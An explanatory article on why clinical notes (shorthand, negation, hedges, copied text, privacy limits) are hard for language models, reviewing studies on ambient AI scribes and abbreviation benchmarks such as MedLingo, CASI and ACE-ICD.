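# How the language and privacy of medical records limit language models

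## What clinical notes are and how they differ from web text

A clinical note is free text that a clinician writes, dictates or signs about a patient's care. Examples include admission notes, nursing notes, radiology and pathology reports, and discharge summaries. Hospitals store them in the electronic health record (EHR), the digital file that also holds a patient's test results, prescriptions and billing codes. Clinical text mining uses computers to turn these notes into facts, labels, codes or predictions. In *Clinical Natural Language Processing*, a lecture at MIT, Agrawal (2022) traces this goal back to a 1969 paper. The newest tool is the large language model, a program that learns to predict text from a very large collection, most of it from the public web. Clinical notes are very different from web text, and privacy law keeps nearly all of them off the web. A model that does well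 on general text or medical exam questions may therefore do worse on a hospital's records.

### What the notes are good for

Much of the demand for information from clinical notes is administrative. Billing staff need codes for diagnoses and procedures. Cancer registries employ trained coders who read pathology reports and type tumour size, grade and spread into a database. *Characteristics of Patient Records and Clinical Corpora* (Dalianis, 2018) calls this work tiresome. Clinical trial recruiters search charts for eligible patients. Researchers want to find everyone with a given disease, or to predict what will happen to a patient. *Lightweight transformers for clinical natural language processing* (Rohanian, Nouriborji and colleagues, 2024) lists predictions of readmission, death, self-harm and adverse drug effects among the uses of notes so far.

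A computer can count the diagnosis and procedure codes in a medical record, but these codes mostly capture orders and bills. In *Modern Clinical Text Mining*, Percha (2021) lists many things that clinicians put in free text, including symptoms and how they change, the interpretation of scans, family history, side effects, housing and money problems, and whether a treatment worked. Agrawal gives the example of a pharmacy record that shows a doctor ordered six weeks of a drug from 1 February. Only the notes reveal that the patient felt sick and stopped taking it on the 5th. A study that relied on the pharmacy record would count six weeks of treatment.

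### One patient, written twice

Here is an invented admission note, in the sort of shorthand that an American hospital doctor might use, with each line decoded.

| The note | In full |
|---|---|
| 68F h/o COPD, HTN, DM2 p/w SOB + prod cough x3d. | A 68-year-old woman with a history of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting disease of the lungs and airways), high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes presents with three days of shortness of breath and a cough that brings up sputum. |
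| Denies CP, hemoptysis. | She reports no chest pain and has not coughed up blood. |
| ROS: 10 systems reviewed, neg except per HPI. | The doctor asked about symptoms in ten body systems and found nothing beyond the history above. A template supplied this sentence. |
| R hip fx s/p ORIF, PT following. | She broke her right hip, surgeons fixed it with metal, and a physical therapist is seeing her. The doctor copied this line from a note two years old. The therapy ended long ago. |
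| Afeb, RR 24, 89% RA. Diffuse wheeze, no crackles. | She has no fever, takes 24 breaths a minute and has an oxygen saturation of 89% on room air. Both lungs wheeze throughout, without the crackling that fluid or infection can cause. |
| CXR ?RLL infiltrate vs atelectasis. | The chest X-ray shows a shadow in the lower lobe of the right lung. It may be infection, or a patch of lung that has collapsed. |
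| Imp: likely AECOPD, can't r/o PNA. PE less likely. | The doctor's impression is an acute flare-up of COPD. Pneumonia remains possible. A clot in the lung (pulmonary embolism) is less likely. |
| Nebs, pred 40, azithro. D/C when abmulating on RA. | She will get inhaled medicines as a mist, 40 mg of the steroid prednisone and the antibiotic azithromycin. She can go home once she is walking ("ambulating", which the doctor has mistyped) without extra oxygen. |

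An exam writer might describe the same woman like this:

> A 68-year-old woman comes to the emergency department because of three days of shortness of breath and a productive cough. She has chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, hypertension and type 2 diabetes. She has had no chest pain and has not coughed up blood. Her temperature is 37.0 °C, her respiratory rate is 24 per minute and her oxygen saturation is 89% on room air. Auscultation reveals diffuse wheezing without crackles. A chest X-ray shows hyperinflated lungs and no infiltrate. Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?

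The exam question differs most obviously from the note in spelling and grammar, but its writer has also done much of the clinical work. The writer left out the hip, because it has no bearing on the answer, and replaced the doubtful shadow on the X-ray with a clear film. The question has exactly one right answer, whereas the doctor who wrote the note had one explanation she favoured, another she could not exclude and a third she thought less likely.

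### The features of clinical language

Outsiders notice the abbreviations first. In the counts Dalianis has gathered, they range from 0.7% of words in a set of Australian notes (which counted acronyms separately, at 1.5%) to about 20% in Hungarian eye-clinic notes. One comparison found rates of 10.6% in patient records and 5.0% in text messages. Ambiguity matters more than frequency, and a study of English clinical text classed a third of the abbreviations as highly ambiguous. "PT" in the sample note means physical therapist, but it can also mean patient, or prothrombin time, a measure of blood clotting. Agrawal's lecture includes the line "Pt given carbo ia for her TNBC. Will dc." The patient has triple-negative breast cancer and is receiving the drug carboplatin through an artery, and the doctor intends to discontinue it. In the sample note, "dc" means "discharge", and a reader who assumed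 the same meaning here would think the doctor intended to send her home.

Clinical notes also leave out subjects and verbs. The sample note describes people without using "is" or "has". Dalianis describes a comparison of Finnish and Swedish nursing notes in which complete sentences were rare and the patient often was not mentioned, since every sentence was about the patient anyway. His own Swedish example, in English, is "Septic pat, unclear origin, roundcultured before Zinacef". The last part, which a reader could not work out with a dictionary, means that staff should take bacterial samples from every likely source of infection, including blood, before they start the antibiotic.

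A large share of any note concerns things the patient does not have. Doctors reach a diagnosis partly by ruling out others, and they write down what they rule out. In BioScope, a hand-labelled collection of English clinical sentences, 13.6% of the sentences contain a negation, and Dalianis cites a study of American radiology reports in which more than half of the expressions contained one. A simple search for "chest pain" (or "CP") would match the sample note even though the patient has no chest pain.

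Hedges are about as common, at 13.4% of BioScope sentences, and harder to interpret. In one Swedish project, two senior physicians rated 6,483 diagnoses in emergency ward assessments on a six-step scale from certainly present to certainly absent. They rated 47.6% as certainly present. The two physicians agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.6. When one of them repeated the exercise, the kappa between that physician's two sets of ratings was 0.73. Because experienced doctors disagree about how sure a colleague was, the reference answers for testing a model on this are less reliable too. Context outside the text can also matter. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, mention a doctor who, purely because a patient keeps asking about recurrence of a cancer, writes that it is unlikely. A model may take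 the same words as a sign that the doctor is considering a recurrence.

Clinical notes contain more misspellings than almost any published text. Dalianis reproduces a table that puts the misspelling rate at 10% in patient records, 0.8% in web text and under 0.5% in newspapers. Other counts for patient records are lower, from 1.1% to 7.6%. Most typos, such as "abmulating", are harmless, but in one Swedish record a single wrong letter changed "no confidence" to "gives confidence". A spelling checker would have missed the error because both phrases are correct Swedish.

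Clinical notes also contain text that nobody wrote for the visit being recorded. A template can insert normal examination findings that no one observed. Copy-forward, the copying of text from an earlier note into a new one, keeps old facts in the present tense, like the hip therapy in the sample. These outdated sentences are harder to spot than abbreviations because they look the same as current ones.

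All of these habits vary with the writer. Headings differ between hospitals, doctors in one specialty may not understand another's terms, and pathologists, who describe tissue samples, spell carefully. In *Comparative Analysis of Japanese Clinical Note Styles*, Arihisa, Nishiyama and colleagues (2026) asked psychiatrists and internists to write up the same two invented patients. For the one with schizophrenia, an internist briefly recorded hallucinations, delusions and difficulty communicating. A psychiatrist wrote that the patient had slept badly and behaved oddly for a week after a graduate school entrance exam, pacing and muttering for about three hours and at times responding to things no one else could see. A model that has adapted to one department's notes may not have adapted to another's.

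### Web text, biomedical literature and how models learn

Clinical notes are often confused with biomedical literature, which consists of journal articles and abstracts, such as those in the PubMed index. Researchers write this literature for readers they don't know, editors correct the grammar, and a great deal of it is publicly available. A clinical note concerns one patient and is written for colleagues who already know the disease. General web text (news, encyclopaedias, forums, shops) is a third category, but in grammar and spelling a journal article is much closer to a newspaper than to the sample note. A language model labelled "medical" may therefore have learned from PubMed without ever processing a hospital note. Rohanian and colleagues warn that models with only general or biomedical training do not always handle the complexities of notes.

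A model's training usually begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from a very large collection. It learns well whatever is common in that collection. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a particular task, such as a few thousand discharge summaries labeled by whether the patient came back within a month. Rohanian and colleagues added a step between the two, continuing the pretraining of small biomedical models on hospital notes before fine-tuning them.

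Many users do none of this. They give a general model an instruction and a note, with no worked examples or fine-tuning, and accept its output. This is called zero-shot use. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with reference answers. Medical benchmarks have often consisted of exam questions like the one above. Transfer is the extent to which a gain on one task or kind of text carries over to another, here from exam questions to clinical notes.

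The obvious remedy would be to add millions of notes to pretraining, but privacy is an obstacle. In the United States, notes are full of protected health information (PHI), which is legally protected because it could be linked to a person. A law called HIPAA governs how health providers and their contractors may use and disclose it. Hospitals do not post notes publicly, so programs that collect web text for training do not find them. Removing identifying details to HIPAA's standards makes some sharing possible, but the collections available to researchers are few and small. Dalianis counts about 1,000 notes in i2b2, one of the two best-known English sets. MIMIC, a family of de-identified record collections from one Boston hospital, is far larger, but its users need credentials and must accept conditions. Liu and colleagues, who worked with it in 2026, ran every model on their own machines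 to comply. Much of what reaches the open web is teaching material that also translates the clinical language, such as Agrawal's slides and the imaginary patient in Percha's review.

The scarcity of shared training data has shaped the field. Percha cites a 2018 survey of 263 papers on clinical text mining, 65% of which used hand-written rules at a time when the rest of language processing had largely moved to machine learning. Writing rules takes an expert's time but doesn't require shared training data.

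### Why clinicians write this way

The simplest explanation for the shorthand is that clinicians lack time, and it is safe enough to use because readers can fill the gaps. According to Dalianis, clinicians write mainly for use inside the hospital and as an aid to memory, and notes for daily use tend to be messier than discharge letters, which more people read. Clinicians wrote this way before they used computers, and Agrawal points to a 1975 linguistics paper on "grammatical compression" in medical records.

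American notes are long, even though clinicians write in a compressed style. In *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021) measured 2.7 million notes at Oregon Health & Science University and found that the median length grew from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018. Record system logs showed that clinicians and their assistants typed only 29.4% of the average note in 2018, while 55.9% came from templates and 14.7% was copied. Many clinicians also dictate, which can replace the intended word with one that sounds similar. A model therefore has to handle a few telegraphic sentences surrounded by a lot of standard wording.

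Many doctors blame billing for the length of notes, because American insurers long tied payment to what the note documented. The evidence for this is suggestive. At Oregon, notes for visits at the fourth billing level were 28% longer than those at the third, but fourth-level visits are also more complicated. But notes kept getting longer after the government relaxed the documentation rules in 2021. In *Two Years After Coding Changes Sought to Decrease Documentation, Notes Remain ‘Bloated’*, Bartelt, Joyce and colleagues (2023) found that average length rose 8.1% between May 2020 and April 2023, according to Healthcare Dive, even though about 40% of clinicians had shortened their notes. Trainees at Oregon wrote notes 26% longer than their seniors did, which suggests that habit and caution play a part. Notes are also evidence in negligence cases, and some clinicians regard a phrase such as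 "low suspicion" as legal protection, so a hedge may reflect fear of a lawsuit as much as the patient's condition.

### Notes that AI drafts

The newest way to produce a note is with an ambient AI scribe, which records the conversation between clinician and patient, transcribes it and drafts a note for the clinician to edit and sign. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of the US hospitals that use Epic, a leading EHR system, had adopted such tools. If these tools produced plain, complete English, a good part of the mismatch with web text might disappear from future records.

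Ambient AI scribes have mixed effects on note length. *Ambient Listening in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a pilot in which the average note grew by about 7% while writing time fell. Van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient scribe in general practice*, observed 535 consultations with twelve Dutch family doctors and found that the treatment plan was 57% longer with a scribe, although the notes recorded 20% fewer symptoms. Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, found that notes in a Stanford emergency department were about 690 characters shorter with a scribe, after adjusting for the kind of patient. That result depends heavily on the adjustment, because doctors chose when to switch the scribe on and tended to do so for younger, less sick people. Setting probably matters more than the technology,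 since a scribe can add more where doctors used to write very little, as in Dutch general practice.

The best evidence on style comes from the University of California, Irvine, which kept both the AI drafts and the final notes. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 71,173 pairs of note sections. The drafts were based on transcripts of conversations and contained a lot of everyday wording. The totals suggest that clinicians mostly shortened the drafts and left the conversational style largely intact, although Cho and colleagues conclude that editing moves the wording towards clinical vocabulary. Clinicians cut lay terms by 28% and clinical terms by 29%, so lay terms made up about 46% of the combined count both before and after editing. Direct swaps, such as "hypertension" for "high blood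 pressure", accounted for only 1.2% of the lay terms that clinicians deleted.

Clinicians did add back some uncertainty. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied 62,811 pairs from the same university. When clinicians reworded a draft, they added hedging to 4,803 sections that had none and removed all hedging from 3,135. The most common substitution was "possibly" for "likely". The study counted "or" and "if" as hedges, so some of the shift is noise, but the direction fits earlier interviews in which doctors said they hedge more than the software does.

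Model-written notes also resemble one another. In the Japanese comparison, Arihisa and colleagues compared 118 physicians' notes with a few from four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and found the models' notes longer, more repetitive and closer to a template. Those models are old now, and the sample was tiny. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a study at a Dutch hospital, found instead that the model's summaries were shorter than the physicians', with a mean of 124 words against 204. They were also more uniform in length, with a standard deviation of 19 words against 114.

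Uniform text is easy to process but may be poor training data. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on real notes, trained fresh copies on those models' output, and repeated the cycle. After four rounds, the vocabulary of the generated radiology reports had fallen from 12,078 words to about 200, and masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the sample. No hospital would train a model purely on machine output, and mixing in real notes with some quality filtering preserved the variety. The experiment shows why it matters to track who or what wrote a note, more than it predicts what will happen.

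Liu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether smoother prose would help. They took 300 hospital stays from MIMIC-III, added AI-written summaries to the records, and had seven models of various sizes write an account of each stay. When the summaries made up half of the record, the main model's accuracy rating was 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than when the added text was copied human writing of the same length. This loss was modest, about half of the variation between runs, though a measure of textual similarity fell for all seven models. When the researchers had an AI reword copied human text without changing its content, they detected no difference. For these models and this task, then, the harm came from the content of the AI-written summaries rather than their wording.

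In the same study, the researchers added one unsupported diagnosis to a note, worded as a possibility. The main model repeated it in its summary in 25% of cases when the condition commonly accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16% when it does not. A clinician who reviewed 24 of the added diagnoses thought that only 14 were truly unsupported by the record. Seven of those 14 appeared in the summary, and the clinician judged that five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

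## Abbreviations: the MedLingo test

Abbreviations are hard for language models for two reasons. Many have several meanings, and the model has to use the surrounding words to choose one. Others have a single usual meaning but rarely appear outside hospitals, so a model trained on web text has had few or no examples to learn from. A model that handles ambiguous abbreviations well can still do badly on rare ones, and the best-known test in this field mostly measures ambiguity.

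The abbreviation "RA", which appears in the sample note, has three meanings listed in *Processing of Short-Form Content in Clinical Narratives* (Kugic, Martin and colleagues, 2024): room air, right atrium (one of the heart's upper chambers) and rheumatoid arthritis. The first line below comes from the sample note, the second comes from that review, and the other two are invented.

| In the note | Meaning | Clue |
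|---|---|---|
| 89% RA | room air | The percentage is an oxygen saturation. |
| RVSP of 46 + RA pressure | right atrium | RVSP is a pressure in the right side of the heart, which doctors estimate by adding the pressure in the right atrium. |
| RA on MTX, stiff in AM | rheumatoid arthritis | MTX is methotrexate, a common drug for the disease, and morning stiffness is a typical symptom. |
| PMH: HTN, RA | rheumatoid arthritis, almost certainly | PMH (past medical history) introduces a list of illnesses. |

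In the heart example, a model that cannot decode "RVSP" cannot use the clue, so one unfamiliar abbreviation can make its neighbours harder to decode. *Deciphering clinical abbreviations with a privacy protecting machine learning system* (Rajkomar, Loreaux and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "45 yo m pt with chronic lbp who failed pt". The first "pt" means patient and the second means physical therapy, which is much easier to work out once "lbp" has been decoded as low back pain.

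Clinicians struggle with abbreviations too, so a perfect score is not the human standard. The title of *No BLT* (Harshe, Soistmann and Goodman, 2026) comes from a surgeon's instruction not to bend, lift or twist. The paper cites a study in which first-year doctors decoded 57% of 30 acronyms from surgical notes, while nurses decoded 30% and dietitians 21%. It also cites a case in which clinicians believed for four years that a patient had cerebral palsy, because an early note used "CP" to mean cleft palate.

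### Why the older test was too easy

For years, researchers tested their systems on the Clinical Acronym Sense Inventory (CASI), a set of snippets from real notes at the University of Minnesota. It has 500 snippets for each of 75 acronyms, all of which have at least two meanings. Some meanings are far more common than others. In a cleaned version of the set, "PT" stands for physical therapy 452 times, prothrombin time 22 times, posterior tibial 21 times and prothrombin once. A program that always answered "physical therapy" would be right in 91% of cases without using the context.

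The snippets can also reveal the answer. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, point to one that mentions an "enterocutaneous fistula" and later an "EC fistula". A model can match the two without any medical knowledge. To reduce the first problem, they kept at most 50 snippets per meaning, which left 59 acronyms, 147 meanings and 5,887 examples. To avoid the second, they built a new test, MedLingo.

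The researchers began with 3,317 discharge notes from MIMIC-IV, the more recent of the large Boston collections, and searched them for strings that look like abbreviations, such as two to five capital letters in a row or short groups of letters joined by a slash. After discarding ordinary English words, they chose 100 terms, some common in the notes and some rare. OpenAI's o1 model helped draft a question for each term, and the researchers revised the questions by hand so that they gave no more context than a terse note would.

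The models had to write out the meaning of each abbreviation without a list of options. Each prompt included one worked example, which wrongly expands "creat" as creatine. A doctor who writes about a high "creat" means creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear. Three language models judged the answers, so that "basic metabolic profile" could count as correct for "basic metabolic panel". The judges disagreed on 4.6% of answers, and the researchers settled those themselves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was both a judge and one of the models tested, which is not ideal, but the low rate of disagreement suggests this overlap made little difference.

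Each score below is the share of correct answers. B stands for billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

| Model | MedLingo | CASI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 0.96 | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 Instruct 70B | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| LLaMA 33B | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| LLaMA 3.1 Instruct 8B | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.54 | 0.44 |
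| OLMo Instruct 7B | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Flan T5 11B | 0.38 | 0.37 |

Despite its leaks, CASI was no easier than MedLingo for most of these models, probably because its balanced version gives so much weight to unusual meanings of common acronyms and its prompts had no worked example. The two tests measure different things, so their scores are not interchangeable. MedLingo has only 100 questions, so a score of 0.96 is compatible with a true rate from about 90% to 98%. Even so, the gap between Claude and the best open model is too large to attribute to chance.

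Extra medical training helped some models and not others. MeLLaMA 13B scored 0.84, against 0.61 for the general model it was based on. Its developers had continued its pretraining on notes from MIMIC, which gave it an advantage because the test was also made from MIMIC notes. Even so, its score shows how much a model can learn from hospital text, since it matched a newer model five times its size. Meditron 70B, whose extra training used journal articles and clinical guidelines, rose from 0.73 to 0.81. But OpenBioLLM 70B, built on the newer Llama 3, scored 0.80, below its base model's 0.83.

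*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026), a later study of medical jargon more broadly, also found no benefit from medical fine-tuning. Models were given a term from a hospital record and five possible definitions. Llama 3.1 8B chose the right one 76.1% of the time and a medically fine-tuned version 74.1%, a difference within the margin of error. Models also had to decide whether a term was jargon in its context, where guessing would score 50%. The general model scored 58.8% and the medical one 53.1%. Of the 368 items that only the medical model got wrong, 367 were ordinary terms that it labelled as jargon. Medical fine-tuning had apparently made it more likely to label any word in a clinical sentence as jargon.

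### How often the web explains an abbreviation

Jia and colleagues also asked whether models fail on the terms that their training text rarely explains. Nobody outside the company can check this for most commercial models, but they could check it for several older open models whose training collections, or close reconstructions of them, are public. One of these collections is Dolma, which contains 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and was used to train the OLMo models.

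It is not enough to count the documents that contain both "CA" and "cancer", because in many of them "CA" means California. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o classify a sample of up to 500 such documents and multiplied the share of relevant ones by the total. This misses pages that use an abbreviation without ever spelling it out, as a page may use "fx" for fracture throughout. So they made a second estimate in the same way from all documents that contain the abbreviation, with or without the full phrase, and took the larger of the two:

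N = max(f₁ × C₁, f₂ × C₂)

Here C₁ is the number of documents with both the abbreviation and its full form, C₂ is the number with the abbreviation at all, and f₁ and f₂ are the shares of relevant documents in the two samples.

Suppose that 40,000 documents contain both "CA" and "cancer", and that "CA" means cancer in 150 of the 500 sampled. The share is 0.3, so the first estimate is 12,000 documents. Suppose also that 2 million documents contain "CA", and that it means cancer in 2 of a second sample of 500. That share is 0.004, so the second estimate is 8,000. The final figure is the larger estimate, 12,000. The second estimate is sensitive to chance. If the sample had happened to include four relevant documents instead of two, both the second estimate and the final figure would have been 16,000. Because the larger estimate is used, overestimates are more likely than underestimates to affect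 the final figure. For the short, common acronyms in CASI, the second share was often zero, so the researchers used only the first estimate.

On CASI, the estimates tracked accuracy fairly well. The rank correlation between a meaning's estimated frequency and a model's accuracy on it ranged from 0.56 to 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With raw counts it was lower, from 0.44 to 0.66, so filtering out unrelated meanings such as California made the estimates track accuracy more closely.

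The frequencies on the web bear little relation to those in the hospital. Across the MedLingo terms, the rank correlation between Dolma and the MIMIC-IV discharge notes was only 0.15, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some of the terms are far out of line:

| Abbreviation | Meaning | Documents in Dolma (estimate) | Uses in MIMIC-IV discharge notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HKS | heel-knee-shin test (of coordination) | 1 | 6,457 |
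| AVSS | afebrile, vital signs stable | 12 | 10,766 |
| EOMI | extraocular movements intact | 875 | 179,351 |
| PRN | as needed | 91,284 | 1,043,282 |
| AFIB | atrial fibrillation | 111,475 | 82,950 |
| GBM | glioblastoma (a brain cancer) | 204,479 | 1,824 |

One column counts documents and the other counts individual uses, so only the order of the terms is comparable. The pattern makes sense because people write about glioblastoma in journals, news stories and patient forums. Doctors record normal temperatures and pulses every day, but people rarely write articles about them.

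The web pages that do explain these abbreviations come from many kinds of sources. Research papers supplied a median of 33% of the relevant documents per MedLingo term, but 61% of those for "Abx" (antibiotics) came from patient forums and 47% of those for "EOMI" from medical encyclopaedias and dictionaries. The same paper traced debunked health claims, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism, mostly to commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles. A developer who removed all such sites from the training data would also lose some pages that explain clinical shorthand, such as the blogs that supplied 36% of the documents for "trach".

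### Larger models and rare terms

Models may fail on hospital shorthand because the web seldom explains it, but their results on AVSS don't prove this. Of the models that Jia and colleagues tested, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet got AVSS right. Anthropic has not published its training data, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Claude was trained on more examples of AVSS or made better use of a few. Claude may also have worked out the meaning from "VSS", a common abbreviation for stable vital signs.

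The original LLaMA models are better evidence, because they differ in size but share the same kind of training text. Jia and colleagues estimate that "AMA" means advanced maternal age in 844 documents. On CASI, LLaMA 7B and 13B never got this sense right, while LLaMA 33B was right 77% of the time and LLaMA 65B 94%. "PAC" means post-anaesthesia care in an estimated 25 documents, and accuracy on that sense rose from 60% in the smallest model to 89% in the largest. A few dozen examples can evidently be enough if the model is large enough to retain them.

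Conversely, some common meanings remained hard to decode. "OP" means "operative" in an estimated 167,626 documents, yet LLaMA 65B decoded it correctly only 40% of the time. "DC" means "discharge" in an estimated 29,024 documents, and accuracy rose from 31% in the smallest model to 72% in the largest. Other meanings likely interfere, since "DC" on the web usually refers to Washington. For ambiguous terms, then, how often the right meaning appears relative to other meanings matters more than the number of documents that use it.

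The correlation also calls for caution because the counts may mostly reflect how well known a term is in general. If a model's accuracy depended directly on the documents it was trained on, it should correlate more strongly with counts from its own training collection than with counts from another collection. But Flan T5's accuracy had a correlation of 0.64 with counts from C4, the collection Jia and colleagues match it with, and 0.65 with counts from Dolma. The two collections overlap heavily, so this does not refute a direct effect of the training documents.

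Developers have also known for some time how to teach models abbreviations without patient records. In 2022, Rajkomar and colleagues at Google took health-related web pages and abbreviated them with a hand-made dictionary, so that "patients with atrial fibrillation can have chest pain" became "pts with af can have cp". They then fine-tuned a model to restore the original text. About half of the web snippets already contained abbreviations, which stayed unexpanded in the answers, so the model learned to leave some abbreviations alone. Running the model repeatedly on its own output largely solved this. The finished system decoded between 92.1% and 97.1% of abbreviations across several sets of notes. In a comparison with board-certified physicians, it scored 97.6% and they scored 88.7%. The method now looks dated, because general models decode many abbreviations without special training, but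 it had already shown that a lack of hospital notes need not prevent a model from learning them.

More recent results suggest that the remaining difficulty comes from rare terms and small models. *End-to-end pipeline for automated heart failure diagnosis* (Tang, Verket and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built in Aachen that compares the words around an abbreviation with example contexts from MIMIC-III. It decoded 96.1% of the abbreviations in CASI, but only 64.5% of those in 302 snippets that clinicians had written for the Google study. The snippets contained more than 380 different abbreviations. MIMIC-III had few example contexts for 100 of them and none for another 59. Google's system had scored about 97% on the same snippets four years earlier, with the help of a much larger model and a dictionary. A high score on CASI is therefore weak evidence that a system can handle the full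 range of abbreviations that hospital staff use.

In *PLACID*, Aithal, Kotz and Mitchell (2026) tested models with 2 to 10 billion parameters, small enough to run on a local device. They chose small models to protect privacy, because using a cloud-based model, though such models are very good at this task, means sending protected health information to an outside server. They reached an accuracy of about 0.81 in expanding clinical acronyms. In one error, a model expanded "CA", meaning cancer, as "cardiac arrest".

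The common abbreviations in American hospital notes are probably no longer much of an obstacle for the strongest general models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now two years old, missed only four of the MedLingo questions. A newer model's score would be hard to interpret because the questions and answers have been public since 2025 and may be in its training data. Misread abbreviations still appear in faulty reasoning on BRIDGE, a benchmark of real clinical text. How much trouble they cause now depends heavily on which model a hospital can use, and privacy rules can lead it to use a weaker one.

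### Abbreviations that only one hospital uses

MedLingo cannot measure how models handle local shorthand, since all its terms come from one hospital. According to Kugic and colleagues, clinicians invent many abbreviations on the spot, and some are used at only one institution. Even official lists conflict. Harshe and colleagues found that "AA" means Alcoholics Anonymous on a Florida hospital's approved list and acute appendectomy on an Idaho hospital's. They asked colleagues at three hospital ethics committees to submit unfamiliar acronyms, and could not find out what two of them, "AVCOOBTC" and "WOALS", meant. More web text would probably not help a model with those two. A distinctive local abbreviation can also reveal which hospital a note came from, which matters for de-identification.

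Kugic and colleagues note that German clinicians often abbreviate words to single letters, so "M." can mean muscle or *morbus* (disease), and "V." can mean vein or *vulnus* (wound). Most research has focused on English and on longer acronyms.

The best evidence on how much local shorthand matters comes from a German cancer centre. In *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding*, Lenz, Ortiz Rosario and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight open Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The training set was more than 500,000 questions and answers made from public catalogues of diagnoses and procedures. They then tested the models on 2,024 short tumour descriptions from the records of the university hospital in Mainz.

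One task was to say whether a description referred to a tumour. After fine-tuning, the models were correct about 99% of the time, and most of their errors involved non-standard abbreviations. An example is "PECA Unterkiefer links", a squamous cell carcinoma of the left lower jaw, where "PECA" is an unusual short form for the cancer. The models had learned standard terminology from catalogues, but not abbreviations like this one.

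The models did much worse at assigning the exact diagnosis code, although fine-tuning raised their accuracy from 1–24% to 41–58%. Here missing information was a larger problem than abbreviations. Reviewers could derive the full code from only 70 of the 100 descriptions they examined. "Renal tumour of the right kidney", for instance, contains no abbreviations but omits whether the tumour is malignant. The code depends on that, so human coders would look for it in the rest of the record.

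A hospital can supply some of the missing context. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of Human-AI Collaborative Workflow in SNOMED CT Mapping*, worked with entries from a Seoul hospital that had a median length of two words, too short to show what an ambiguous abbreviation means. Their system, based on GPT-4 Turbo, also received the name of the department, so it could expand "PCI" from cardiology as percutaneous coronary intervention, a procedure to open a blocked artery. If the department was not enough, the system searched the web. The study did not measure how much the expansion step contributed, but the idea is sensible because a human colleague relies on the same information. Lenz and colleagues suggest adding a hospital's own jargon to the fine-tuning examples.

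### Whether spelling abbreviations out helps

If abbreviations were a major cause of error, spelling them out should improve a computer's performance on tasks that use the note. A good place to check is billing, where coders assign each hospital stay a set of codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). *ACE-ICD* (Le, Haddadan and Thieu, 2025) found that 22% of the passages that experts had marked as evidence for a code contained an abbreviation. In one discharge summary, the only evidence for a urinary tract infection was "uti", which an earlier coding system, KEPT, missed.

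ACE-ICD is a modified version of KEPT. Llama 3.1 70B first rewrites the training notes with every abbreviation spelled out. The coding model then trains on both versions of each note, with a penalty whenever its predictions for the two differ. This method, called consistency training, can help even when no abbreviations are expanded. In that case, the model processes the same note twice, with different parts of its network randomly switched off, and the penalty makes its predictions more stable.

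Le and colleagues tested the two components separately on the 50 most common codes in MIMIC-III. Macro F1 gives every code equal weight, while micro F1 pools all the decisions, so common codes count for more.

| Training method | Macro F1 | Micro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| KEPT | 69.6 | 73.5 |
| KEPT with expanded notes | 70.0 | 73.8 |
| KEPT with consistency training | 71.2 | 74.7 |
| ACE-ICD (both) | 71.6 | 75.0 |

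Spelling out the abbreviations added 0.3 to 0.4 points, with or without consistency training, which itself added 1.2 to 1.6. The complete system was significantly better than KEPT, but Le and colleagues reported no test of whether the small gain from expansion alone could be chance. On a separate set of 50 rare codes, ACE-ICD raised macro F1 from a previous best of 40.3 to 54.0. That comparison does not isolate the effect of expansion either, and a good part of the gain came from the choice of starting model.

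Inaccurate expansions hurt performance. Llama 3.2 1B expanded only 18.8% of abbreviations correctly, and training on its output gave a macro F1 of 70.5, lower than consistency training with no expansion. Llama 3.1 70B got 60.8% right, but this understates its ability because the scoring required an exact match and rejected "deep vein thrombosis" where the reference answer was "deep venous thrombosis". Other errors were real, such as expanding "opa", an oropharyngeal airway (a device that keeps a patient's throat open), to "office of personnel administration".

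Tang and colleagues found a larger benefit in a different task, linking phrases in a text to entries in a standard medical vocabulary. Expanding abbreviations before linking raised F1 from 76.6 to 78.8 on a set of clinical notes, but made almost no difference on MedMentions, a set of abstracts from biomedical papers (47.0 without expansion, 46.8 with it). This is expected, since writers of journal articles usually spell out an abbreviation at first use and clinicians rarely do.

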